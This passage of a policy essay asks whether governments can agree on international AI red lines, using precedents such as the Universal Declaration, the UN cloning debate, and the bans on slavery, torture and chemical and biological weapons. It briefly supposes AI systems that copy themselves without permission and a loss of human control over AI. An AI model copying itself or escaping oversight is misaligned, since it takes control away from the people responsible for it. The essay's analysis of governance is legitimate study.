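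A ban is sometimes harder to agree on than a goal. Nearly every government would endorse curing cancer, but many would reject a ban on experiments with embryos. An AI red line is also unconditional, so a government that accepts one must think not only that an outcome is bad but that avoiding it matters more than anything it could gain by taking the risk. An example from Rawls suggests how hard this can be. He thought a democracy could take slavery off the political agenda for good, but he listed the use of nuclear weapons among the questions that would stay on it.

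The premise that some outcomes are bad by everyone's standards is strongest for catastrophes. A pandemic that killed a large part of humanity would be terrible for a liberal, communist, Confucian or Muslim government, and for one that cared only about staying in power. A few people might welcome human extinction for religious or philosophical reasons, but they do not run states. Governments agree less about lesser harms than they appear to. Even the ban on killing, as Taylor noted, is universal only "under certain circumstances and for certain categories of persons". Governments also disagree about whether mass surveillance is bad at all.

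But a red line prohibits an act, and states may disagree about whether that act leads to the catastrophe the red line is meant to prevent. Two governments can be equally afraid of losing control of AI and still disagree about whether automating AI research makes that likely. This disagreement about facts should be easier to resolve than a religious dispute because evidence can change people's minds, but decisive evidence might not exist until the disaster happens.

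The premise about compliance is the weakest of the three. Governments can comply for different reasons, but those reasons must hold even when breaking the ban is tempting. Governments also need some assurance that others are complying. One that sincerely regards a technology as evil may still build it if it believes a rival is secretly doing so. Rawls wrote that two hostile states negotiating a treaty should make it public knowledge that neither would gain by breaking it. For AI, that would require inspection, penalties or some other way to remove the gain from cheating, and agreement on a ban's wording provides none of these.

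### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the usual evidence that people with opposed beliefs can agree on rules. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none. Eight states abstained: Saudi Arabia, South Africa and six countries with communist governments.

During the drafting, UNESCO asked thinkers around the world for their views on human rights. Jacques Havet, who coordinated the survey, wrote that the answers reflected "nearly all the world's national groups and nearly all ideological approaches", according to UNESCO. UNESCO published many of the answers in 1949, with an introduction by the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. He described a meeting at which champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. When someone expressed astonishment, they replied that they agreed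 about the rights as long as nobody asked them why. Maritain was certain that his own justification was the only true one. In a passage that Taylor quotes, he added that this did not prevent him from agreeing in practice with people who were just as certain of theirs.

Later writers often attribute the reply to the drafters of the Declaration. But Maritain placed it at a UNESCO meeting, and the historian Samuel Moyn points out in *On the champions of human rights* that Maritain was not directly involved in making the Declaration. The story is therefore better evidence about UNESCO's circle than about the governments that voted. Some of those governments did question the reasons for the rights, or at least their content, as when Saudi Arabia objected to a right to change one's religion.

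A more serious charge is that many peoples had no vote. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule in 1948, so the vote could not show that every major outlook supported the text. Defenders can answer that newly independent states accepted the Declaration later. In 1960, after many of them had joined the UN, the General Assembly's declaration on ending colonial rule called on all states to observe the Universal Declaration faithfully. Gabriel also notes that scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. These are good replies, but they depend on what happened after 1948.

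AI red lines are open to the same criticism. The 76 experts at the London meeting that The Future Society reported on came from 16 countries. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Governments in those regions could reasonably refuse to treat a finished list of red lines as their own.

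The Declaration shows that governments can agree on a long list of rules without agreeing on a philosophy. It is much weaker evidence that they will comply with those rules. Voting for it created no treaty obligation, so a government risked little by supporting it.

### Human cloning at the United Nations

A ban on cloning human beings should have been easier to agree on. In December 2001 the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating a cloned embryo to produce a child. Hardly any government defended the practice, and Singapore's delegate later called opposition to it unanimous.

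Governments disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which researchers create and destroy cloned embryos for medical research. By 2003 there were two rival proposals, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Costa Rica had drafted a treaty against all human cloning, and 45 states, including the United States, Italy and Nigeria, sponsored a resolution supporting a total ban. Belgium and 13 other states, including Brazil, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, sponsored a competing resolution in favor of banning reproductive cloning and letting each country decide about cloning for research.

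Neither side got its treaty. In November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the debate for two years. The motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, and the committee took no action on either proposal. The General Assembly put the subject back on its agenda for the following year, but in November 2004 delegates gave up on a treaty and turned to a non-binding declaration.

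The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning insofar as they conflict with human dignity and "the protection of human life". The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarizes the committee debate, which shows why this wording failed to unite states. South Korea's delegate said that "human life" meant different things in different countries, cultures and religions. Britain and China would not support language that could mean a ban on therapeutic cloning. Both sides appealed to human dignity. The United States cited it in voting for the text, and Sweden, which voted against the text, agreed that reproductive cloning violated human dignity.

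Before the committee approved the text, Belgium proposed adding to the preamble that states should not permit practices contrary to human dignity, "such as the reproductive cloning of human beings". The amendment condemned the one practice that everybody opposed, yet it passed by only 59 votes to 47, with 41 abstentions. Supporters of a total ban probably feared that naming only reproductive cloning would suggest that other human cloning was acceptable.

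The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. Belgium and Sweden had already said they did not consider themselves bound, and Britain said its research would continue. Moral views do not fully explain the votes. Norway, for example, banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the text because it saw no merit in a non-binding declaration.

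Negotiators can ban what everyone opposes and leave out the rest, but this works only if those who want a wider ban do not see the narrow one as permission for everything else. If negotiators had agreed on a narrow ban in 2002, there might now be a treaty against reproductive cloning. But the American delegate said that nobody should produce human life in order to destroy it for another's benefit. For those who regard an embryo as a human life, a ban on reproductive cloning alone would have let researchers continue to do that. A clause stating that the treaty authorized nothing might have eased this objection, though perhaps not enough.

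For AI, this favours separate agreements over a single long list of bans. Governments that would accept a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons might reject a treaty that also restricted how they watch their own citizens. It also favours defining each ban so that it avoids related disputes. For instance, a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission should not depend on agreement about how far AI may help design better AI.

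### When agreed words hide disagreement

Even people who agree on a narrow ban may disagree about what its words mean. Rawls wrote that an agreement on principles of justice is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to reason about the principles and what evidence counts in applying them.

Gabriel found the same problem when he asked whether an overlapping consensus could supply values for AI. The survey of 84 guidelines had found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. But some people who endorse "fairness" may mean only that a system should be free of bias, while others may also mean that its benefits should reach the poor. Gabriel warned that such terms might be "placeholders" for disagreement and that talk of a consensus "may be premature". He was concerned that people had different ideas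 of what a principle required, not that they had different reasons for supporting it.

Later work has made the difficulty look worse. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence from the human preference data used to train AI systems. In a substantial share of cases, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer, so somebody has to make a judgement that the principles don't supply. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that conflicts between values should stay visible in deliberation. Both papers are about AI behaviour, but treaty negotiators face much the same choice between exposing a disagreement and choosing wording that avoids it.

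One critic has already raised this objection to the Global Call, complaining that the central question was what the lines are. Segerie replied that the campaign had put its examples in a separate Q&A. Turning examples into rules will be harder. Some of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought "self-improvement" was too ambiguous to enforce, since it might cover even an ordinary program that makes other programs run faster.

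All laws have disputed borderline cases, and a ban can survive those disputes as long as governments agree about the central cases. Governments argue about what counts as genocide or torture, for example, and the bans survive. The cloning declaration lacked that agreement because the main dispute was about therapeutic cloning.

Negotiators could do better by following Sunstein's advice to move towards particulars. They could name specific acts and accept that the rule will be crude. One former researcher at a leading AI company described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". States that distrust one another have good reason to want such a rule, even if it sometimes forbids something harmless.

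Where a rule can't be that simple, states could agree in advance on how to decide whether someone has broken it. IDAIS proposed developing tests for its red lines before any system was at serious risk of crossing them. This comes close to what Rawls thought an agreement needed. Governments would still have to accept the same tests and trust whoever ran them.

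## Piracy, slavery, genocide and torture

Bans on piracy, slavery, genocide and torture bind every state, including states that never signed a treaty on them. The governments that accepted these bans did not share a religion or political system, and they had quite different reasons for doing so.

### Piracy and licensed raiding

Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and try its crew, whatever their nationality. This power, called universal jurisdiction, comes from custom. The International Law Commission is now drafting articles on piracy. Fife (2026) reported for its drafting committee, in *Prevention and Repression of Piracy and Armed Robbery at Sea*, that every state has jurisdiction over the crime. Under the draft, states must give themselves the power to try pirates but need not use it. The committee also covered autonomous ships, including AI-controlled ones, and left the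 technical terms undefined because the technology is changing fast.

The American legal scholar Kontorovich argues in *The Piracy Analogy* that the wickedness of pirates, the "enemies of all mankind", does not explain universal jurisdiction, though lawyers often say it does. For centuries every maritime nation licensed privateers, who robbed merchant ships much as pirates did and often shared the proceeds with the government. People also regarded war crimes and massacres as worse than robbery at sea, yet universal jurisdiction did not extend to them.

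Kontorovich suggests that pirates were different because no government protected them, so a state could punish them without risking a quarrel with another state. Opinio Juris' *Theorising Universal Jurisdiction* (2019) mentions another practical explanation, the need to police the sea. Kontorovich does not claim to give a full account, and his evidence is better at ruling out a reason than establishing one. But a shared interest in safe trade fits the history well, and a government could want its merchants' cargo to arrive whatever its moral outlook.

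Banning privateers was harder, because governments had to give up something they used themselves. In 1854, at the start of the Crimean War, Britain and France agreed temporarily to spare neutral trade, an arrangement that lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856* describes as a modus vivendi. Seven European powers made it permanent at the peace conference two years later. The *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* states that "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". Its preamble cites legal uncertainty that caused disputes between neutral and warring countries and could lead to serious conflict, but does not condemn robbery.

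According to *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, the declaration was a package deal, and it began the modern practice of opening a treaty to all powers to create universal rules. It bound only the powers that joined. The United States refused because it wanted any such agreement to protect all private property at sea, a policy that Crawford says ended on 7 December 1941. The country had stopped using privateers long before then. When its war with Spain began in 1898, it announced that it would follow the Paris rules as a matter of "policy", without accepting a legal duty to do so.

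Pirates still attack ships. gCaptain's *U.S. Claims Control of Hormuz as Ship Attacks Hit New High* reported one such attack, on a cargo vessel in the Red Sea in July 2026. These attacks do not weaken the ban on piracy, because private criminals do not create customary international law. If an AI red line were aimed at criminals and terrorists, their violations would not weaken it either. A red line on something governments want to do themselves would be more like the ban on privateering, which a major power declined to sign for 85 years.

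### The slave trade

In 1800 international law permitted the slave trade, and Britain dominated it. According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned the trade for British subjects in 1807.

The pressure came mainly from Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) and from evangelicals inside it. Kaufmann and Pape argue that these campaigners cared less about a universal human community than about the soul of England. They saw slavery as one of several connected evils, along with a corrupt aristocracy and church hierarchy, for which God would punish the country. In 1807 the three largest dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 percent of English adults, but the campaigners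 succeeded because the main political factions sometimes needed their support.

People supported ending the slave trade for different reasons. Martinez (2013), in *Human Rights and History*, points out that once British planters in the West Indies could no longer import slaves, they wanted the same ban for their French competitors. Some abolitionists argued from natural rights, and many from religion. In 1814 about 750,000 of Britain's twelve million people signed petitions for a stronger clause against the slave trade in the peace treaty with France.

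In February 1815, eight European powers at the Congress of Vienna declared the slave trade repugnant to humanity and universal morality, but left each government to decide when to end it. The declaration was soft law and had little immediate effect. Traders shipped an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850.

Britain then spent decades negotiating treaties against the slave trade through what Martinez calls "a combination of bribes, threats, and moral argument". By the early 1840s more than twenty nations had signed, including all the Atlantic maritime powers, according to her book *The Slave Trade and the Origins of International Human Rights Law*. The treaties eventually extended to the Arab world and East and West Africa, according to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021). Some treaties set up mixed commissions, which were courts with judges from different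 countries, in places such as Sierra Leone, Cuba and Brazil. The commissions heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. In their busiest years they may have dealt with one in five or six ships in the trade.

France and the United States resisted because they suspected British patrols were a cover for control of the seas. Popular anger in France over British searches of French ships forced Britain to suspend a search agreement in 1845. Slave traders exploited such gaps by changing flags. Britain was more forceful with weaker countries. Parliament authorized searches of Portuguese ships in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845, without either country's consent. In 1850, after a short naval conflict with Britain, Brazil began to enforce its own ban. Cuba, the last large importer, followed in 1867.

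Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade led to about 5,000 British deaths, mostly from disease, and cost an average of about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries gave about 0.23 percent of their income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Ships, diplomacy and courts account for only about 0.05 percentage points of the British figure. Most of the rest is business that Britain lost by leaving the trade, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how much it would otherwise have earned. Even if the true figure was half as large, the policy was very expensive for a government said to be acting from self-interest.

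### From the slave trade to slavery

Many governments that had given up the trade still allowed slavery itself. The League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926 defined slavery as a condition in which someone exercises powers of ownership over a person. Its parties promised to abolish slavery "progressively and as soon as possible", again without setting a date. Saudi Arabia kept slavery legal until 1962 and Mauritania until 1981.

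By then, international bodies were treating the ban as universal. In 1966 the International Law Commission gave the ban on the slave trade as an example of a peremptory norm, and in 1970 the International Court of Justice named protection from slavery among the obligations that each state owes to all the others. In 2001 the Commission listed the ban on slavery among those whose peremptory status was "clearly accepted and recognized". Forced labour still affects millions of people, but Martinez notes that no country officially defends slavery.

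### Genocide

No commercial lobby defended genocide. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who lost most of his family in the Holocaust, coined the word in 1944 and pressed UN delegations to outlaw the crime. Cuba, India and Panama sponsored a resolution declaring genocide a crime under international law, and the UN General Assembly adopted it unanimously at its first session, in December 1946.

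The resolution covered the destruction of racial, religious, political and other groups. The Genocide Convention, which the General Assembly adopted two years later, protects only national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. The Soviet Union and several other governments, some of them Latin American, opposed including political groups. Some argued that membership of a political group was too changeable to define. They also feared that a government that crushed a rebellion might be accused of genocide. Several Western governments helped to remove a clause on destroying a group's culture, worried that it might apply to their treatment of indigenous peoples.

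The resulting ban was narrow and left out some terrible crimes, including the mass killing of political opponents, but it passed with no votes against. Governments that wanted wider protection accepted the narrow text, whereas many supporters of a total ban in the cloning debate refused a partial one. The governments that accepted the narrow text had less reason to fear that it would be taken as permission for what it left out, because murdering political opponents was already a crime almost everywhere.

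Some states joined the Genocide Convention but rejected the International Court of Justice's power to hear disputes under it. When the General Assembly asked the court whether they could do so, the judges went further in their 1951 opinion than the question strictly required. Only five years after the General Assembly's first resolution on genocide, they said that the principles behind the convention were binding on states "even without any conventional obligation". They cited the resolution and the convention's moral purpose, but hardly any evidence of state practice. Their reasoning is closer to Bin Cheng's theory of instant custom than the International Law Commission's method seems to allow.

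The court did not call the ban on genocide peremptory until 2006, when it said this was "assuredly the case". By then, genocides had taken place in Rwanda and Bosnia, and other governments had done little to stop them. Most states had found the rule easy to accept because they had no plans to commit genocide and took on no clear duty to send troops against those who did. The governments responsible generally denied the crime rather than claiming a right to commit it.

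### Torture

Torture was different, because many governments were using it when they agreed to ban it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had prohibited it in 1948, but the prohibition got little attention until the early 1970s, when Amnesty International began a worldwide campaign. Reports of torture under the military governments of Greece and Chile helped the campaign. Sweden and the Netherlands took up the issue at the UN, and in 1975 the General Assembly adopted a declaration against torture without a vote.

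The Convention against Torture followed in 1984. It allows no exception for war or any other emergency, and a party that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must either extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Several governments disliked the idea of outsiders investigating them, so the convention lets a state accept the absolute ban but opt out of the UN committee's power to open inquiries.

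In 1998, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander, and declared the ban on torture peremptory because of the importance of the values it protects. The International Court of Justice also found the ban peremptory, in a case that Belgium brought against Senegal for failing to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and then took refuge in Senegal. His victims had filed complaints there in 2000, but Senegal had delayed for years.

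The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012* (2012) gives three pieces of evidence that the ban on torture is peremptory: it appears in many international agreements, almost all states have put it into their domestic law, and governments regularly denounce torture in national and international forums. The judges did not ask how many governments refrain from torture in practice. They based their ruling against Senegal on the Convention against Torture, so the remark about peremptory status did not decide the case. They also held that the treaty's duty to prosecute did not cover acts committed before the treaty took effect for Senegal in 1987, which shows that even a peremptory ban does not automatically bring every means of enforcement with it.

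Torture remains common. After the attacks of September 2001, American government lawyers defined it so narrowly that they could approve waterboarding, while the president insisted that the United States did not torture. Breaches that are condemned leave a rule intact, but if state practice has to be generally consistent with a rule, widespread secret torture should count against the ban on torture. The court in effect gave more weight to laws and public condemnation than to what happened in police cells. This is defensible, because laws and official statements are also state practice, but it means that a ban can reach the highest legal status without ending the conduct it forbids.

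### Interest, moral campaigns and coercion

Shared interest explains most of the ban on piracy and much of the Paris declaration on privateers, neither of which needed a mass movement. It explains the ban on the slave trade much less well. Kaufmann and Pape considered whether Britain wanted to deny slaves to its competitors, and found that by the late 1830s almost the only British people to benefit from this would have been the West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence. Most other people in Britain would have paid more for sugar. In a study described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan examined votes on ending the naval patrols and found that ideology was the main reason for supporting the patrols.

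Martinez thinks that many abolitionists were sincere, but that Britain would not have campaigned so hard if abolition had devastated its economic and political interests. Britain also cared about its reputation. Critics could ask why a country that opposed the African slave trade tolerated the enslavement of Europeans by the Barbary pirates of North Africa. *Do ourselves credit and render a lasting service to mankind* argues that Britain took costly action against the pirates largely to show that it was consistent.

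Moral campaigns put slavery, genocide and torture on the agenda, and without them none of the three bans would probably have appeared when it did. They were much less able to make foreign governments comply. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts, of which coercion of Brazil and Cuba was a large part, with ending about 80 percent of the slave trade. They are sceptical that international institutions helped, since the law of the time protected slave ships from search. Martinez gives law a larger role, arguing that Britain could not rely on its navy alone and that the treaties would have been ineffective without the navy. The two accounts are closer than they look, because the law could obstruct the patrols, which is why Britain spent so much effort on changing it.

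No strong state similarly enforced the bans on genocide and torture. This probably helps explain why governments have broken them so often, although torture is also much easier to hide than a slave ship.

Coercion is the hardest of the three forces to reproduce for AI. Britain forced Portugal and Brazil to accept searches of their ships, but it could not do the same to France or the United States, which decided on their own to stop importing slaves. A red line on advanced AI would have to bind the United States and China, and neither can coerce the other as Britain coerced Brazil.

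### Were these bans imposed?

A government that dislikes a proposed AI red line can object that universal prohibitions have always been rules imposed by the strong. Britain's campaign against the slave trade supports this objection. Samuel Moyn criticized Martinez for assuming that Britain acted out of benevolence, and recalled that a contemporary had described the policy as "war in disguise". Kaufmann and Pape regard the campaign as a costly moral action, but they still call its programme closer to cultural imperialism than to respect for other peoples. European governments later used the suppression of slavery to justify conquering Africa. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that liberals should use force sparingly and look for alternatives, without expecting easy ones.

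Martinez answers that the archives hold thousands of pages of private letters in which naval captains, judges and officials express disgust at the slave trade. Not all of them can have been deceiving themselves. This rebuts the claim that the motive was purely imperial, but it doesn't show that the countries under pressure had a free choice. A better reply is that opposition to slavery was never only European. Enslaved people in Haiti rose up in 1791 and ended slavery there four decades before Parliament voted to free the slaves in Britain's colonies.

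The later bans fit the objection less well. Cuba, India and Panama brought genocide before the General Assembly. In 2006 the African Union asked Senegal to try Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, "on behalf of Africa", and a special court in Dakar convicted him of torture and other crimes in 2016. Belgium's lawsuit was only one part of a campaign that Chadian victims had started.

Apartheid is the clearest counterexample, because the pressure came from Asia, Africa and the communist countries while the leading Western powers held back. In 1946 India complained to the UN about South Africa's treatment of its Indian population, and South Africa replied that this was a domestic matter. As more African and Asian countries became independent, they widened the complaint into a campaign against the whole system of racial rule. The General Assembly condemned apartheid as a crime against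 humanity in 1966. In 1973 it adopted a convention against apartheid that grew out of a proposal by Guinea and the Soviet Union. The United States, Britain, Portugal and South Africa voted against it.

Governments supported the campaign against apartheid for different reasons. Newly independent states saw apartheid as a continuation of colonial rule, and the Soviet Union saw a chance to embarrass the West. Western governments came to accept that apartheid was wrong but objected to the convention's broad criminal provisions, and some had investments and Cold War interests to protect. The apartheid government objected for decades without gaining an exemption, and in 2001, when South Africa was already a democracy, the International Law Commission included racial discrimination and apartheid among its peremptory norms.

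The apartheid campaign shows that states without the strongest armies or economies can lead efforts to create a universal ban. It also shows that such a ban can cover how a government treats people inside its own borders, as a red line on mass surveillance would have to. But South Africa was unusually isolated, and far more governments conduct mass surveillance than ever practised apartheid.

The objection therefore holds for part of the slave-trade campaign, but not in general. It also confuses how a ban started with whether states now accept it. Brazil stopped importing slaves under British military pressure, but no Brazilian government today wants the trade back. Coercion at the start may still leave resentment, which is a practical reason to involve more governments in drafting an AI red line from the beginning.

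### How long it took

| Prohibition | Early declaration | Main treaty | Statements that it is peremptory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | 1815, on the slave trade | 1926 | International Law Commission, 1966 (slave trade) and 2001 |
| Genocide | 1946 | 1948 | International Law Commission, 1966; International Court of Justice, 2006 |
| Torture | 1948, and separately in 1975 | 1984 | Yugoslavia tribunal, 1998; International Court of Justice, 2012 |
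| Apartheid | 1966 | 1973 | International Law Commission, 2001 |

Piracy does not fit the table because the ban grew out of centuries of practice, without a founding declaration. For the others, the time from the first declaration to a statement of peremptory status ranges from twenty years to a century and a half. Genocide was the quickest, if one counts the International Law Commission's 1966 report, which mentioned it only as an example. If one counts only the International Court of Justice, genocide took sixty years, and torture took 37 from the 1975 declaration. These dates are rough because judges can announce a norm's status only when a suitable case reaches them, and the norm may have had that status for years by then.

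The ban on genocide became binding on states outside the convention unusually fast, because the Holocaust had just ended, the convention was narrow, and hardly any government thought it was giving up something useful. The ban on slavery took longest because plantation owners, shippers and treasuries made money from slavery. A ban on an AI system that nobody has built or wants might therefore take hold about as fast as the ban on genocide. The slave trade is the more worrying comparison for systems that companies expect to make them rich, because 52 years passed between the Vienna declaration and Cuba's decision to enforce its ban.

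## How weapons came to be banned

Governments acquire weapons for security, and a government that gives up a weapon has to worry about rivals that keep it. This makes weapons bans a closer precedent for restricting advanced AI than the bans on slavery and torture. Attempts to ban chemical weapons, biological weapons, blinding lasers, landmines and nuclear weapons have had very different results in law and in how armies behave.

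### The Red Cross study of custom

In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, published the best-known study of which rules of war bind every state. A conference of governments and Red Cross societies had asked for it in 1995, because some states at war had not joined the relevant treaties and few treaties cover civil wars. Researchers in nearly 50 countries reported on their own states' practice, and the ICRC searched its archives on almost 40 recent conflicts.

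Jean-Marie Henckaerts, who edited the study with Louise Doswald-Beck, explained its method in *Customary law* (2005), an issue of the ICRC's journal. The method largely resembles the one the International Law Commission later set out, and both require proof that armies avoid a weapon out of legal duty. Henckaerts thought that treaties and official statements calling for restraint could usually supply that proof. Restraint that follows a public controversy also helps, since it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

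The United States objected to the study. In *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross*, Bellinger and Haynes (2007) argued that the study relied too much on what governments say and write, and too little on what their forces do in war. They also thought it gave too little weight to the states with the most military experience. The International Law Commission's 2018 guide counts official statements as practice, which supports the study on the first point. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because a rule about a weapon has little effect if the countries that own the weapon disagree with the rule.

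Despite criticism, courts and governments have used the ICRC's study of customary international humanitarian law (IHL) heavily. *Assessing the authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study* (2022) found that those who cite it increasingly treat it as highly authoritative. The ICRC's *Twenty years on* (2025) acknowledges that criticism continues.

| Weapon | Main treaty | Are the main military powers members? | Does the ban on use bind non-members? | Main reasons for joining |
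|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1993 | Yes | Yes | Reciprocal at first, later also military and humanitarian |
| Biological | 1972 | Yes | Yes | Military, with humanitarian support |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | Yes | Yes, according to the ICRC | Humanitarian and military |
| Landmines | 1997 | No | No | Humanitarian |
| Nuclear | 2017 | No | No | Humanitarian |

### Chemical weapons

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Such shells hardly existed yet. The United States refused to join. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, saw no sense in condemning a weapon that nobody had developed, and doubted that gassing sailors was crueller than drowning them by torpedoing their ship.

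The promise failed in the First World War. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. German officials argued that the declaration covered only projectiles. Soon both sides were firing gas shells as well, and by 1918 gas had killed roughly 90,000 people.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war, whatever the means of delivery. It did not stop anyone from making or storing them, and it applied only between members. Many governments weakened it further by reserving the right to retaliate if an enemy broke it first. *Biological Weapons (Rule 73)*, a chapter of the ICRC study (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), counts 37 such states. For them the protocol was a no-first-use pledge, which they made largely in return for the same pledge from others.

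The pledge worked best between enemies that could both use gas. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the protocol, and Japan used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other in battle, even as Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps.

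In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that neither fear of retaliation nor the limited usefulness of gas fully explains why states refrained from using it. Armies had disliked or doubted other new weapons, such as the submarine, and adopted them anyway. Price thought that the 1899 declaration had set gas apart before any general staff had a reason to defend it, so governments had to justify using gas in a way that they never had to justify high explosives. An old association between poison and treachery strengthened the taboo, as did exaggerated warnings between the wars about gas attacks on cities. Price also connected the taboo with ideas about how "civilized" nations fought each other, and those ideas may be one reason Italy felt free to use gas on Ethiopians.

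Price's account explains well why people put gas in a category of its own. It explains restraint in the Second World War less convincingly, because either a taboo or a fear of retaliation would have produced the same behaviour. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia suggests that the taboo was weak without the fear. So do Iraq's gas attacks on Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, which met only a feeble international response.

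By the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had other reasons to want a total ban. Their stocks were ageing and dangerous to keep, they had better weapons, and Iraq had shown what smaller states could do with gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. It forbids members to make, keep or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, even in retaliation, and allows no reservations to its articles. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit chemical plants, and members restrict sales of some chemicals to non-members. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 28,000, and both have finished destroying them.

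Only a few states remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, among them Egypt, Israel and North Korea. According to the ICRC's *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*, the ban on using chemical weapons still binds these states, as well as armed groups, as customary law. States outside the treaty don't have to declare stocks or admit inspectors, because those duties exist only in the treaty.

Syria was also outside the convention when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened to bomb, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and within weeks Syria had joined the convention. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, but it had not declared everything. International investigators later held the government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma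 in 2018. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN body that had assigned blame for the Khan Shaykhun attack. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets after both the 2017 and 2018 attacks, the second time with Britain and France. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote.

Syria always denied using gas, and no government claimed that states may use it. Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua v. United States*, a rule stays intact when the accused state denies breaking it and other states condemn the violation, so the ban remained law. But the ban did little to protect the people of Khan Shaykhun. Syria's case shows that even a treaty with inspectors depends on powerful members being willing to act on what the inspectors find.

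### Biological weapons

The 1925 protocol left states free to develop and store biological weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, mainly for military reasons. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, a country with nuclear weapons hardly needs them, and they are cheap enough to appeal to poorer enemies. Public revulsion also made the decision popular. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971.

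The resulting Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. The American government could accept these terms because it was giving up its own weapons regardless of what other states did.

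The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them on secret weapons work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he left for the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too, and there were no inspections to show them that they were wrong.

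Governments then spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and might expose commercial and defence secrets. Both risks were real, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. An AI red line would face the same difficulty if a forbidden experiment looked like ordinary research.

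Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck nevertheless conclude that the ban on using biological weapons is customary international law. Of the 37 states that had reserved a right to retaliate with them, 17 had withdrawn the reservation by the time of the study. Another 18 had joined the 1972 convention, which bans possession and so made such retaliation unlawful for them. That left only Angola and Israel. The editors infer that states "believe that these weapons should not exist". The Soviet programme does not seriously weaken this conclusion, because Moscow hid it and never claimed a right to it, and because the rule covers use rather than possession.

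### Blinding lasers

Armies began using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs long before anyone banned a laser weapon. By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company offered one for sale in 1995. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had been pressing for a ban since the 1980s. In October 1995 governments agreed to the ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons one by one.

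The protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is their only purpose in combat or one of several. It covers only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Members also must not transfer such weapons to anyone.

The wording protected almost everything that armies wanted to keep. They could still use lasers to find ranges, guide weapons and disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if somebody went blind as a side effect. They could also use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. The protocol does not forbid states from developing or owning blinding lasers, and it has no inspections. Because the ban depends on what a laser's designers intended, a government could try to evade it by claiming that the laser was meant to damage sensors.

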